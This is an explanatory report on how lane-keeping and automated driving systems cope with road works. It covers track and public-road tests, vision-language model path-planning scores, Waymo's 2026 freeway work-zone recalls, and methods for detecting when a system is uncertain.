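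Cones that left the lines visible had no effect on lane detection. When cones stood on a line, the camera could detect the line only if they were at least six feet apart, and barrels interfered slightly more than cones. This part of the test measured how much paint the cones hid, not whether the vehicle could follow them. Cones at the 65-foot maximum spacing for a 65 mph taper would hide very little paint. A system could therefore pass this part and still drive through a row of cones that closed its lane.

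The result may not apply to production cars. University of Minnesota Center for Transportation Studies' *Autonomous vehicles* describes the minivan as an experimental testbed. The minivan also steered poorly on sharp curves with ordinary markings, so its software may have caused some of its trouble in the simulated road works. Neither account gives the number of runs.

A more recent study, SRF Consulting's *Steering the Future*, tested vehicles that anyone can buy, including a Tesla Model Y, a Toyota Corolla and a Hyundai Elantra. It also tested a Volvo semi-tractor because the truck's camera sits much higher above the road. SRF, an engineering firm, did the work for the state with ViaSight, which analyses driver assistance systems.

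The team first drove 15 scenarios at MnROAD, with different channelising devices and different methods of removing old lines, and then tested the vehicles in live road works, including sites in Austin and Princeton, Minnesota. Because the researchers had no access to the carmakers' software, they compared lane data from a control vehicle with the status of each production system, as SRF Consulting's *Lane-Keeping System Evaluation in MnDOT Work Zones* explains. This comparison can show that a system disengaged where ViaSight's software still detected a lane, but not exactly why, since the two systems may have responded to different features of the road.

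In the first results from the track, all four vehicles did well in a variety of layouts and disengaged only momentarily in certain conditions. ViaSight's president, Phil Magney, rated the Tesla highest, with the others not far behind. A couple of the cars briefly lost the markings, which he thought understandable because the team had removed or masked several stretches of paint.

SRF Consulting's *New Podcast Episode*, a summary of a discussion with the firm's researchers, reports that most systems follow painted lines very well but many do not yet recognise a row of drums or cones as the edge of a lane. In some cases the driver had to intervene immediately to avoid a collision. Car A had the same weakness in 2020, so at least some newer production systems still have it.

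These findings suggest that a car's performance in road works depends heavily on whether the lane is marked with continuous paint or separate objects. Seeing lane centring handle several repainted lane shifts is poor evidence that it will handle a site marked mainly with drums, although a driver may expect it to.

The study also compared ways of removing old lines. Water blasting worked best, while grinding and black masking tape sometimes caused errors in the vehicles' sensors. The federal manual allows lines to be covered with tape that matches the road, so a line covered according to the manual can still cause camera errors, perhaps because the tape's edges stand out against the surrounding surface.

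The study's design could have produced useful numbers. A tender notice on BidNet Direct that closely matches the project called for quantitative results and a comparison of common marking methods. These included raised markers with and without an old line beside them, and drums or cones with and without an existing line. Such pairs would help show why a car failed. With drums, for example, a car that fails only when the old line is present has probably been misled by the line, while a car that fails in both cases probably cannot use the drums as guidance at all. The notice also required tests with glare from different directions and at different times of day.

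SRF's public accounts do not give the number of runs, interventions or miles for any of these combinations. The accounts come from the firm that did the work, partly through a podcast for a general audience, and they describe the results only in words such as "many" and "most". Even if a car had passed each of the 15 track scenarios once, its true failure rate could be as high as 18% at the usual 95% confidence level, assuming the scenarios were a random sample of road works. They were not, because the team chose them to cover particular markings and removal methods.

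### Trials of more automated vehicles

The tests of production cars covered only driver assistance. Pennsylvania's trials involve vehicles designed to do more of the driving themselves, although a safety driver stays on board on public roads. PennDOT's *Automated Driving System (ADS) Demonstration Project* reports a federal grant of $8,409,444 for the work. The team planned to test first in simulation, then on a closed track and finally in live road works.

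The U.S. Department of Transportation's *PennDOT Tests Safe the Integration of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* describes two scenarios on the closed track. In one, a closure forced the vehicle to shift across two lanes. In the other, traffic in both directions took turns on a single stretch of road, controlled by a signal. The team ran both scenarios with and without radio messages between the vehicle and equipment at the site. This is a good way to test how much the messages help, because the layout stays the same.

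As well as testing radios, the project involves coatings that would make markings and cones easier for machines to detect, and detailed maps of the temporary layout, according to Penn State's *Safe Integration of Automated Vehicles into Work Zones*. At the U.S. DOT meeting, the team said it planned to fit smart units to about 100 channelising devices. A vehicle tested at such a site would have help that most road works do not offer, so its success rate there would not apply to road works with ordinary cones.

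These accounts describe the simulation tests as successful but do not report how many runs the vehicles completed or failed. The live tests were to cover a conventional road, a freeway and a mobile operation, in which the works move along the road. The full set has 16 or 17 scenarios, according to the federal accounts. PennDOT and its partners are due to submit a final evaluation report that describes any complications, and it could include the missing counts.

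The project's stated goal is for automated vehicles to get through road works as safely as attentive human drivers. Testing this would take far more runs than a demonstration normally includes. If attentive drivers made a serious error at one site in 1,000, an automated vehicle would have to pass about 3,000 independent sites without a serious error before its makers could be 95% confident that its rate was no higher. They would also need to define a serious error the same way for both groups and test them at equally difficult sites.

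In a demonstration on Interstate 395 in Virginia, the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute set up a path of cones on a closed road. A worker directing traffic wore a vest that broadcast the wearer's position, and the vehicle had to read the worker's sign. The vehicle read the sign with varying accuracy, so the team attached a motion sensor to the pole and transmitted whether the sign showed STOP or SLOW. This was a sensible solution, but it made the test easier, and a successful run no longer showed that the vehicle could read the sign by itself.

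The institute's researchers acknowledged that the demonstration did not represent the demands of operating in public traffic. Only two or three people were in the road works, and all wore the vests. In a separate project with an automated truck that carries a crash cushion behind road crews, the team worked mainly between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m., when the light was good and traffic was below its peak, and avoided heavy rain and fog. These choices protected people during early trials, but they also mean that the results cover the easier conditions.

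### Scores on recorded road works

Recorded images let researchers test software on hundreds of sites without putting anyone at risk, and compare different models on identical scenes. But the recordings may not represent the road works that drivers usually meet. For ROADWork, Ghosh and colleagues took 2,338 photographs in and around Pittsburgh. They found the other 5,078 images by running detection software on existing videos and then choosing by hand, with a preference for variety. This selection is good for training a detector on unusual objects, but a model's error rate on these images does not measure how often it would fail at real sites.

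Several carmakers have begun to build vision-language models, which process both images and text, into their driving systems. Liao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Work Zones challenge VLM Trajectory Planning*, tested six such models on ROADWork. They had each model predict the path a vehicle should take, then compared the prediction with the route driven in the recording.

They measured the average distance between the two paths and the distance between their end points, both in pixels. A case counted as a failure if the average distance exceeded 50 pixels and the end-point distance exceeded 100. Mainstream models failed in 68.0% of cases by this definition, according to the paper's abstract.

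The paper's results table gives a different measure, the share of scenarios in which more than half of the cases failed. This ranged from 70.37% for GPT-4o to 81.93% for SimLingo, a model built for driving. The two measures can differ widely for the same predictions. A model that failed six out of ten cases in every scenario would fail 60% of the cases but 100% of the scenarios.

The table also appears to give the wrong failure share for Gemini 2.5. It lists 80.00% for 911 scenarios, but the other five rows imply a total of 1,168, which would make the share 78.0%. This does not affect the overall range. More importantly, all six models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

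Some of the failures may also have little to do with road works. Qwen2.5-VL's end-point error averaged 285.90 pixels on ROADWork and 106.38 on ordinary driving scenes from nuScenes. Road works were clearly harder for it, although differences between the two sets of images may explain part of the gap. But its average error on ordinary scenes was already above the 100-pixel threshold, and a model that draws inaccurate paths everywhere will fail many road works cases even if it understands the temporary layout.

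Models trained for the task can do much better. Software that Ghosh and colleagues trained on their own dataset had average errors of 22.68 pixels for paths and 80.58 pixels for end points, both below the thresholds that Liao and colleagues used. The comparison is rough because the two studies may have tested different images and set the task differently, but it suggests that a general-purpose model's failure rate is a poor estimate for a system trained on road works.

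A wrong path on video does not necessarily mean a crash, partly because a pixel represents different distances in different parts of the image. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a sideways error of 50 pixels is 0.5 m at a distance of 10 m, but 3 m at 60 m.

The length of the predicted path also affects how far apart the end points are in the image. With the same camera, a point on the road 10 m ahead appears 150 pixels below the horizon, and a point 30 m ahead appears 50 pixels below it. If the correct path ends at 30 m and the model's path ends at 10 m, the end points are 100 pixels apart even if both lie in the middle of the correct lane. A car following the shorter path would drive too slowly or stop early, but it would not hit the cones.

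The pixel threshold can also miss dangerous errors. In the earlier example of two possible lanes, the car had only 0.85 m to spare on each side. At a distance of 60 m, a sideways error of 0.9 m is 15 pixels, far below the failure threshold, so the software could pass the test with a path that clips a cone.

Another reason is that recorded video does not respond to the software's decisions. A real car replans its path many times, so it may correct an error about a distant point as it gets closer. But small steering errors may also build up, because each one takes the car to a position the recorded driver never occupied, where the next image could be unlike anything in the test. The recorded route is only one way through the site, so a model that chooses another open lane gets a high error for a path that may be safe.

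A crash also requires that the car has something to hit and that neither the driver nor automatic braking prevents the collision. A failure share of 68% therefore does not mean that a car with one of these models would crash at two sites out of three. It is also not an upper limit on crashes, since paths that pass can still be dangerous.

Liao and colleagues then built REACT-Drive to reduce these errors. Before the drive, a vision-language model turns past failures into rules, such as returning to the original lane after passing the works, and into short programs that plan a path according to those rules. During the drive, the system looks for a past case similar to the current scene and runs the program stored for it. With Qwen2.5-VL as the underlying model, REACT-Drive cut the average path error to about a third of that of the models alone.

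It also produced a path in 0.58 seconds, while a model the researchers fine-tuned took 17.90 seconds. At 65 mph, a car covers 55 feet in 0.58 seconds and about 1,700 feet in 17.90 seconds. The slower model would finish planning long after the car had passed the end of a 390-foot taper, too late for even an accurate path to be useful.

The researchers also evaluated REACT-Drive on data a vehicle collected at 15 real road works, where its path errors were consistently lower than those of the other methods. This is a better check than reusing the original dataset because the sites were new to the system. However, the researchers measured path error, not how many of the 15 sites the vehicle could have driven through without help.

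## What has happened when driverless cars met road works?

Two early failures of driverless taxis at road works happened on city streets. The Waymo car in Chandler stopped at cones in 2021 and needed help, and in 2023 a car from Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, drove into wet concrete at a construction site in San Francisco. A car that misreads road works on a city street may just get stuck or block traffic, but on a freeway the same mistake can take it past road workers at full speed. Waymo began taking passengers on freeways in November 2025, and by the end of May 2026 its cars had entered closed freeway road works at least thirteen times.

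### Thirteen entries on three dates

The most reliable account is *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the recall report Waymo filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The first six incidents were in Phoenix, one on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April. The cars did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned road works. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a lane closure and into lanes where work was under way. The total may be higher, because Waymo also refers to "other events" that it does not describe.

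Twelve of the thirteen incidents in the filing happened on two days. It is unclear from the filing whether the cars on each day met the same closure, but the clustering suggests several did. Cars that run the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same site, so one confusing layout can cause several failures before anyone at the company reacts.

Elliot Slade, who was travelling from San Mateo to San Francisco with his fiancée, was probably in one of the seven Bay Area cars. In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, he describes lanes merging confusingly as the car approached the works, with construction signs, lights and police ahead. The car then sped up. A highway patrol car chased it, and it eventually left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood. His account fits the filing's description of cars that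 "enter and drive at speed", though a passenger cannot tell what the software detected.

Press accounts differ on when the recall happened. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) links it to the pause in freeway rides in May, while others place it in June. According to the filing, Waymo's Safety Board first reviewed the problem on 1 June, asked for more information and decided on the recall on 8 June. NHTSA's acknowledgement letter (2026) dates Waymo's report to 12 June, and the first version of the filing is dated 17 June.

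The recall covered all 3,871 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system that were capable of driverless freeway operation. Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect. It owns the cars and could fix them by updating their software.

### Failing to recognise the works, and choosing to enter them

Waymo said in the filing that the cars failed to recognise the road works "and/or" gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. That wording leaves unclear which cause applied to each car on 18 May. The Phoenix cars did not recognise the ramp-closure signs, which points to the first cause.

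The second cause is a decision error because it can occur even when the car has detected the closure correctly. Suppose a car is approaching a coned-off lane when another vehicle cuts in ahead of it. The software compares the expected penalty for staying in lane with the expected penalty for moving between the cones. It estimates a 20% chance of a collision if the car stays and assigns a collision a penalty of 100, so the expected penalty for staying is 20. The expected penalty for moving over is the estimated chance that the lane is closed, multiplied by the penalty for entering a closed lane.

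| Fault | Estimated chance that the lane is closed | Penalty for entering a closed lane | Expected cost of entering | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails to recognise the closure | 10% | 50 | 5 | Enter |
| Gives the closure too little weight | 99% | 10 | 9.9 | Enter |
| Neither | 99% | 50 | 49.5 | Stay |

Better cameras or more training images could fix the first fault by raising the 10% estimate. They would not fix the second, because the car would still enter the lane even if the software estimated a 100% chance that it was closed. To fix that, engineers would have to raise the penalty or add braking in the car's own lane as a third option.

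These numbers are invented, and Waymo's software may not use explicit penalties at all. The two kinds of error can also overlap. If the real chance of a collision was only 2% and the car estimated 20%, it gave the other vehicle too much priority because it had misjudged what that vehicle would do. Still, Waymo's remedy has a separate change for each cause, one to improve recognition and the other to give road works more priority over other hazards.

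Neither cause fully explains why the cars kept driving at speed inside the road works. A car that enters a closed lane to avoid a collision could slow down once the danger has passed. Waymo's third change addresses this by making the car slow down when it detects that it "may be" in road works. Responding before detection is certain is sensible because slowing down unnecessarily is usually less dangerous than driving fast past a road crew, although it adds some risk of being hit from behind on a freeway.

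### The fix, and eleven more entries

After its cars entered road works in Phoenix, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it could improve how they learned of closures and responded to them. It restricted freeway driving again after its cars entered road works in the Bay Area. SFist's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Freeway Service After Weird Construction Zone Incident Goes Viral* (2026) reports that the second restriction suspended freeway rides in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami.

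The company began updating the software on 16 June and reached every affected car by 29 June. It also changed its operations to identify planned road works better and keep cars out of them. Freeway operations began to resume on 25 June. Public freeway rides returned on 29 July, starting in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

The entries then started again. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that 11 cars entered closed freeway lanes from 1 October onwards. Three of them did so on 9 November, three days after Waymo narrowed the conditions in which its cars could operate to reduce their exposure to freeway closures. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* attributes the same figures to Waymo's second recall filing.

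| Waymo's measure | Next reported entries |
|---|---|
| Restrictions and operational changes after the Phoenix entries | 7 on 18 May |
| Software update and further operational changes in June | 8 between 1 October and 6 November |
| Narrower operating conditions from 6 November | 3 on 9 November |

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from running or testing driverless cars on any California freeway. It described them as "an imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the DMV cited an incident on 5 November in which three cars entered road works, and one the next day involving the highway patrol. Waymo then paused driverless freeway trips in its other markets.

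Waymo filed the second recall on 19 November, covering 4,488 vehicles with its fifth- and sixth-generation systems. It was still working on the remedy the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Infobae reported on 25 November that freeway service was still suspended. To resume the service in California, Waymo must show the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to road works and emergency vehicles, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

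The November ban is much cruder than the earlier measures, but it is easier to apply, because the company needs only an ordinary map to keep a car off freeways altogether. Keeping a car away from freeway road works alone requires someone to know where the works are, or the car to detect them in time. The Phoenix entries show how hard that is, because those road works were planned and the cars entered them anyway.

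Better information about road works could make narrower restrictions work. In Attack of the Fanboy's *San Francisco man says he feared for his life*, Scott Moura of the University of California, Berkeley, says transport agencies are already working to feed construction data into exchanges that connect to vehicles. This would help most with planned closures, if crews report when they actually put out and remove the cones. It would not stop a car that has already identified a lane as closed from entering it to avoid something else.

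### Why the entries give no failure rate

The filing does not give the number of freeway road works that Waymo's cars passed. The closest figure is the company's claim, quoted by SFist, that its cars safely navigate construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. At 10,000 a day, they would have passed 380,000 in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and thirteen entries would mean about one failure in 29,000. But the company's figure includes city streets, where Waymo does much of its driving. If only one in a hundred of those road works was on a freeway, the rate would be about one in 290.

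Even the second figure could be too favourable. Many freeway road works close only a shoulder or leave the lanes where they are, and a car can pass those without interpreting a row of cones. A useful denominator would be the number of closures that required a car to leave its lane, take another ramp or change its route. Waymo's restrictions also changed during the period, so the number of closures its cars met probably varied from week to week.

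For the same reason, we can't tell how much the June update helped. Waymo reported thirteen entries in 38 days before it and eleven in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, but freeway service had meanwhile returned gradually and expanded to Austin. The update prevented most failures if the cars met ten times as many closures in the autumn, but it may have achieved little if they met fewer. The later entries do show that it did not eliminate the problem.

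Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the eleven later entries. This is reassuring, but even if the entries were independent, the chance of a collision per entry could be as high as 24% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Three of the entries happened on one day, so the eleven are probably weaker evidence than that figure assumes. Workers may also have prevented some collisions by getting out of the way.

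Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* quotes company data showing 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers. Even if that figure is accurate, the cars could still be poor at handling freeway closures, which make up a small part of their driving. The same article describes a CNN analysis that found hundreds of alleged robotaxi incidents, including failures to obey emergency road closures. That total can't be added to the count for road works because it covers many kinds of incident.

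### Police, remote assistants and test drivers

A Level 3 car in difficulty can at least prompt the driver to take over. In the Waymo incidents, police officers sometimes had to intervene from outside the car. Slade recalls officers shouting "Stop Waymo" during the chase in May, apparently without effect.

On 6 November, highway patrol cars were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco so that debris could be cleared, and a driverless Waymo tried to get past them. The officers stopped it, at some risk to themselves. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) reports that several officers had to block its path with their cars before it stayed back. Potter describes footage of one officer swerving in front of it to force it to slow down. This was debris clearance rather than ordinary road works, but a driverless car could also try to pass police who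 are protecting a road crew.

The highway patrol said it had no communication with Waymo about the incident. California adopted rules in April 2026 that should make contact easier. According to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, companies must respond to calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, and officials can tell a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes. At 65 mph, a car travels about half a mile in 30 seconds and more than two miles in two minutes. These powers can keep later cars out of a closure, but they are too slow to stop one already driving towards the cones.

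Gestures are faster, but the car has to recognise them and keep obeying them when the person is out of view. On 8 May, a Waymo stopped at an intersection when an officer signalled, according to AutoSpies. Passing traffic then blocked its view of the officer, and the car moved forward and collided with another vehicle. A human driver would normally remember the signal and wait. Waymo recalled the software for this fault too, and finished the update on 6 November. The crash did not happen at road works, but a truck can hide a worker with a STOP sign in the same way.

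Remote assistance is the closest substitute for a driver who can take over, and Waymo's June remedy made more of it available to cars entering freeway road works. Its main weakness is delay. In KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026), Andrew Hawkins, transportation editor of The Verge, points out that communication delays become a serious problem at 70 mph. If an assistant needs five seconds to understand the scene and reply, a car at that speed travels more than 500 feet, farther than the 390-foot taper in the earlier example. At 25 mph it would travel about 180 feet, so remote help is much more useful if the car slows down early.

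SFist reports that a second video from Slade, the passenger, shows a remote operator taking control before the car entered the works. This is the outlet's interpretation of the video, and the recall filing mentions no such takeover. If SFist is right, the remote operator did not prevent the car from entering.

For now, Waymo has put trained specialists back behind the wheel for its freeway tests. Unlike remote assistants, they can act even when the car has not recognised the road works and does not ask for help.

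## Can the system tell in time that it is uncertain?

A remote assistant, or a Level 3 driver who has looked away, can help only if the car alerts them. One obvious design is to send an alert whenever the system is uncertain which lane to follow. This works only if the system's uncertainty rises early enough for someone to respond before the car makes a mistake.

In the simplest version, the software attaches a confidence score to its estimate of the lane and raises an alarm when the score falls below a threshold. This can turn out in four ways:

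| Lane estimate | Result |
|---|---|
| Right and confident | No alarm, and the car continues correctly |
| Right and unsure | A needless alarm |
| Wrong and unsure | A useful alarm, if it comes early enough |
| Wrong and confident | A silent failure, with no alarm |

The Hyundai Ioniq 5 that drifted at a merge in Wang and colleagues' study belongs mainly in the last row. It detected the lines clearly, so a confidence score for line detection would probably have stayed high.

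Disengagement records understate how often this kind of failure happens. *OpenLKA* attributes more than 60% of the disengagements in its data to poorly visible markings, but that count leaves out cars that fail without disengaging, as car B sometimes did on the federal test track. Even when a system disengages or drifts badly, drivers often have little or no time to react.

### Confidence and calibration

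A neural network usually produces a raw score *z* for each option and converts these scores into percentages with the softmax formula, *p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σ exp(*z*ⱼ). The percentages add up to 100% over the options the designers provided. If the only options are the old lane and the new lane, the network divides 100% between them even when crews have closed both.

A network's percentages are useful only if they match how often it is right. This match is its calibration. The figures below are invented, for 1,000 lane estimates at road works:

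| Stated confidence | Estimates | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 480 | 80% |
| 75% | 300 | 195 | 65% |
| 55% | 100 | 50 | 50% |

This system is overconfident in every row. Its average confidence is 85%, but it is right only 72.5% of the time. The expected calibration error is 12.5 percentage points. This is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the rows, weighted by the number of estimates in each. If the system raises an alarm when its confidence is below 90%, it misses 120 of its 275 errors.

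Engineers can correct overconfidence with temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by a number *T* before applying softmax. With two options and *T* = 2, a confidence of 90% becomes 75%. This brings the percentages closer to the system's actual accuracy but leaves the estimates in the same order of confidence. In the table, relabelling the top row as 80% would fix its calibration, but its 120 errors would still be among the system's most confident estimates.

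A system could be perfectly calibrated and still be useless as an alarm. If it were right 72.5% of the time and reported 72.5% confidence every time, that figure would be correct on average but would not help to pick out the errors. A useful confidence score also has to be lower when the system is wrong.

### Disagreement between networks

Another method is to train several networks separately and compare their answers. *Entropy* measures how evenly an answer is spread over the options, from 0 bits for complete certainty to 1 bit for an even split between two lanes. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2025), a review of methods for detecting unfamiliar objects, divides total uncertainty into an aleatoric part, which is the average entropy of the individual answers, and an epistemic part. For a group of networks, the epistemic part is their disagreement:

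disagreement = entropy of the average answer − average entropy of the answers

Suppose three of five networks assign the old lane a probability of 95% and the other two assign it 5%. The average is 59%, which has an entropy of 0.98 bits. Each network's prediction has an entropy of 0.29 bits, and the difference of 0.69 bits measures how much the networks disagree. If all five had assigned 59%, the total entropy would be the same but the disagreement would be zero. High entropy without disagreement suggests a blurred image rather than a layout the networks have not learned.

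The method fails when all five networks wrongly give the old lane a 95% probability. This is a real danger at road works, because networks trained on the same data, with few road works in it, are likely to make the same mistake.

Running several networks also takes computing time. The camera model that Sahu and colleagues built for road works takes 9.6 milliseconds per image on a desktop graphics card. Five copies run in turn would take 48 milliseconds, which is fast enough for driving. SimLingo, the much larger driving model they compared it with, takes 727 milliseconds, so five copies would take 3.6 seconds, nearly all of the four-second taper in the earlier example.

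### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single best answer with a set of answers that contains the right one at a guaranteed rate. Engineers run the system at *n* sites where they know the correct lane. At each site they record *s* = 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the system assigned to the correct lane. For a 90% guarantee, they sort these values from smallest to largest and take the one in position 0.9 × (*n* + 1), rounded up, as the cut-off *q*. At a new site, the set contains every lane to which the system assigns a probability of at least 1 − *q*.

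With 99 sites, the cut-off is the 90th smallest value. If that value is 0.60, the set contains every lane with a probability of at least 40%. When the system gives the old lane 55% and the new lane 45%, both are in the set, and the car has reason to raise an alarm. But in the earlier example, where an outdated map cut the new lane's probability to 28%, the set would contain only the old lane, and the car would follow it without an alarm.

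The guarantee permits errors like this at up to 10% of sites. It also assumes exchangeability, which roughly means that the new site comes from the same mix of sites as the calibration sites. If engineers calibrate on ordinary roads and the car then reaches road works, the assumption fails and the guarantee no longer holds.

Including a few road works in the calibration data doesn't solve this. If they make up 1% of the data, the system's sets can leave out the right lane at every one of them and still meet the 90% target overall, provided they contain it on 91% of ordinary stretches. Engineers can calibrate on road works alone, but they need at least 99 independent sites for a useful 99% guarantee and 999 for 99.9%. Even then, the guarantee may not hold in a state where crews set out cones differently.

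### Detecting unfamiliar scenes

Engineers can identify unusual scenes by measuring how much they differ from the network's training data, rather than by using the network's confidence. The network summarises each image as a list of numbers, *z*. A common measure of the image's distance from the training images is *d*² = (*z* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*), where *μ* is the average of *z* over the training images and Σ describes how the numbers vary together across those images.

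The *energy score*, −*T* log Σ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*), uses the size of the raw scores, which softmax discards. Softmax gives the first option a confidence of 88% whether the raw scores are 10 and 8 or 2 and 0. With *T* = 1, the energies are −10.1 and −2.1. The higher energy in the second case suggests that the network found less evidence for either option.

However, how unfamiliar a scene looks may not reflect how dangerous it is. A barrier in an unusual colour could trigger an alarm even though the lane is clear. A residual marking on clean asphalt may look like any other lane line, and the car could follow it without detecting anything unusual.

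### Checking lines against cones, maps and traffic

A car can also estimate the lane from separate kinds of evidence and check whether they agree. If the painted lines put the lane's centre at *y*₁ and the cones put it at *y*₂, the conflict is *D* = |*y*₁ − *y*₂| / √(*σ*₁² + *σ*₂²), where *σ*₁ and *σ*₂ are the typical errors of the two estimates. With typical errors of 0.2 m and 0.3 m, a gap of 1 m gives *D* = 2.8. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 180 comparisons. At 15 images a second, that could happen every 12 seconds, so the system should act only on a gap that persists over several images.

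This check could catch a silent failure, because the conflict appears even when the system is confident about the old line. The farther ahead the car can detect the lane, the earlier it finds the conflict. In the earlier example of a lane that moves 3.5 m over a 390-foot taper, the gap reaches 1 m about 34 m into the taper. A car at 65 mph that detects lines and cones 40 m ahead would find the conflict just before the taper, about 1.2 seconds before it drifts over the new left-hand line. With a range of 100 m, it would have about 3.3 seconds.

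The evidence also has to be independent. An old line and an outdated map can agree and both be wrong, because they both show the layout from before the road works. The paths of cars ahead are more useful, since their drivers have already had to interpret the cones. But a car taking an exit or a work truck entering the closed lane would make the check unreliable, and at night there may be no traffic to follow.

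Sahu and colleagues' planner has a simple rule of this kind. It normally centres the car between the lane boundaries it predicts, but within 25 m of detected road works it follows its separately predicted path instead. The car covers 25 m in 2.8 seconds at the test speed of 20 mph, and would cover it in less than one second at 65 mph.

### Experiments in unfamiliar conditions

In *LanePerf*, Wu, Slieter and colleagues (2025) tested how well several of these measures show that a lane detector is doing badly. They trained CLRNet, a leading lane detector, on residential streets, in clear weather or by day, then ran it in ten other conditions, which included city centres, rain and night but not road works.

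The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed lanes and false ones. The detector trained on residential streets scored 0.60 on similar streets, 0.41 on urban ones and 0.37 in parking lots. Each method estimated the F1 score for a stretch of about 200 images without access to the correct answers.

| Method | Average error in estimated F1 | Rank correlation with true F1 |
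|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.130 | 0.669 |
| Average confidence plus a fixed correction | 0.176 | 0.669 |
| Share of lanes above a learned confidence threshold | 0.183 | 0.635 |
| Distance from training features | 0.168 | 0.628 |
| Energy score | 0.213 | 0.559 |
| LanePerf | 0.117 | 0.727 |

Plain average confidence beat the methods meant to correct its overconfidence. Wu and colleagues explain that the corrections fitted familiar conditions too closely and did not carry over to new ones. The energy score did worst in parking lots, where its rank correlation was 0.169. Wu and colleagues left out disagreement between networks because of the computation it requires.

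LanePerf, the paper's own method, combines features of the detected lanes with a general description of the whole image. The description helps when the detector finds no lanes, which could mean that there are none or that it has missed them all. LanePerf was the most accurate method overall, but its average error of 0.117 is about half the drop from residential streets to parking lots.

The test also doesn't show that LanePerf could warn a driver. LanePerf rates a stretch of 200 images, which takes nearly seven seconds to record even at 30 images a second. A car crosses the taper in four seconds. A detector could do well for most of a stretch and fail in the one second that matters. Wu and colleagues designed the method to help engineers find weak spots in large collections of recordings, and an average over several seconds is good enough for that.

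Sahu and colleagues included road works, but only simulated ones in this part of their study. They trained their models in two simulated towns and tested them in four others. They counted a predicted line as correct if it lay within 0.5 m of the true one on average.

| What the camera model predicted | F1 in familiar towns | F1 in new towns |
|---|---|---|
| Lane boundaries | 0.97 | 0.52 |
| Road works boundaries | 0.72 | 0.17 |
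| Path to drive | 0.97 | 0.40 |

Adding lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances, made almost no difference in the new towns. The models' errors there came from unfamiliar road layouts more than from poor images.

The study also shows how a confidence threshold can fail in a new place. The model reported a road works boundary only if its confidence was at least 0.30. In one new town, this gave an F1 score of 0.08. Lowering the threshold to 0.03 raised the score to 0.36 without changing any of the predicted lines, because the model had drawn many boundaries correctly but given them very low confidence.

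Some of its errors were probably confident ones. Sahu and colleagues do not measure calibration directly, but they report a penalty for confidence scores that do not match whether a line is there. Before weighting, this penalty rose from about 0.06 in familiar towns to 1.56 in new ones. If it is a plain average of binary cross-entropy, the usual measure, a model that always answered 50% would score 0.69, and a score of 1.56 would only be possible if some answers were confident and wrong.

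### How many alarms would be false?

Even a good uncertainty detector can produce mostly false alarms, because most passages through road works succeed. This would happen if, for example, a car failed at 1 in 100 road works and its alarm went off before 90% of the failures, but also at 5% of the sites it would have passed safely.

In 10,000 road works there are 100 failures, and the alarm catches 90 of them. It also goes off at 495 of the 9,900 sites the car could have handled, so only 90 of the 585 alarms, or 15%, are true. In general, the share of alarms that are true is *rd* / (*rd* + (1 − *r*)*f*), where *r* is the failure rate, *d* is the share of failures flagged and *f* is the share of safe passages flagged.

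Engineers can move the threshold, but catching more failures means raising more needless alarms. These figures are also illustrative:

| Setting | Failures flagged | Safe passages flagged | Missed failures | Needless alarms | True share of alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few alarms | 60% | 1% | 40 | 99 | 38% |
| Middle | 90% | 5% | 10 | 495 | 15% |
| Many alarms | 98% | 20% | 2 | 1,980 | 5% |

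Going from the first setting to the second catches 30 more failures but adds 396 needless alarms, or about 13 for each extra failure caught. The next step catches only eight more failures and adds 186 needless alarms for each. That could still be worthwhile if the alarm only makes the car slow down a little, but much less so if it calls a driver back to the wheel each time.

The share of alarms that are true also depends on how well the car drives. If the car failed at 10 in 100 road works, 67% of alarms at the middle setting would be true, with no change to the alarm itself. As cars get better at road works, a larger share of their alarms will be false unless the alarm improves too.

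Late alarms make the figures worse. If 30 of the 90 useful alarms come too late for anyone to act, only 60 of the 585 alarms prevent a failure, or about one in ten. A test that counts an alarm as correct whenever it precedes the failure, even by a tenth of a second, would still count all 90.

Relying on lane confidence alone could trigger very frequent alarms. Yang and colleagues found openpilot unsure in 8% of seconds on clear markings, which adds up to nearly five minutes in every hour. A takeover request in each of those seconds would be intolerable. Smoothing the confidence score over time would reduce the number of alarms but also delay the useful ones.

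A figure like 90% is also hard to verify, because testers can measure it only when the system fails. If an alarm flags 90 of 100 failures, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 82% to 95%. If the system fails at one in 100 road works, testers need about 10,000 sites to collect 100 failures.

### Would a road works detector be a better trigger?

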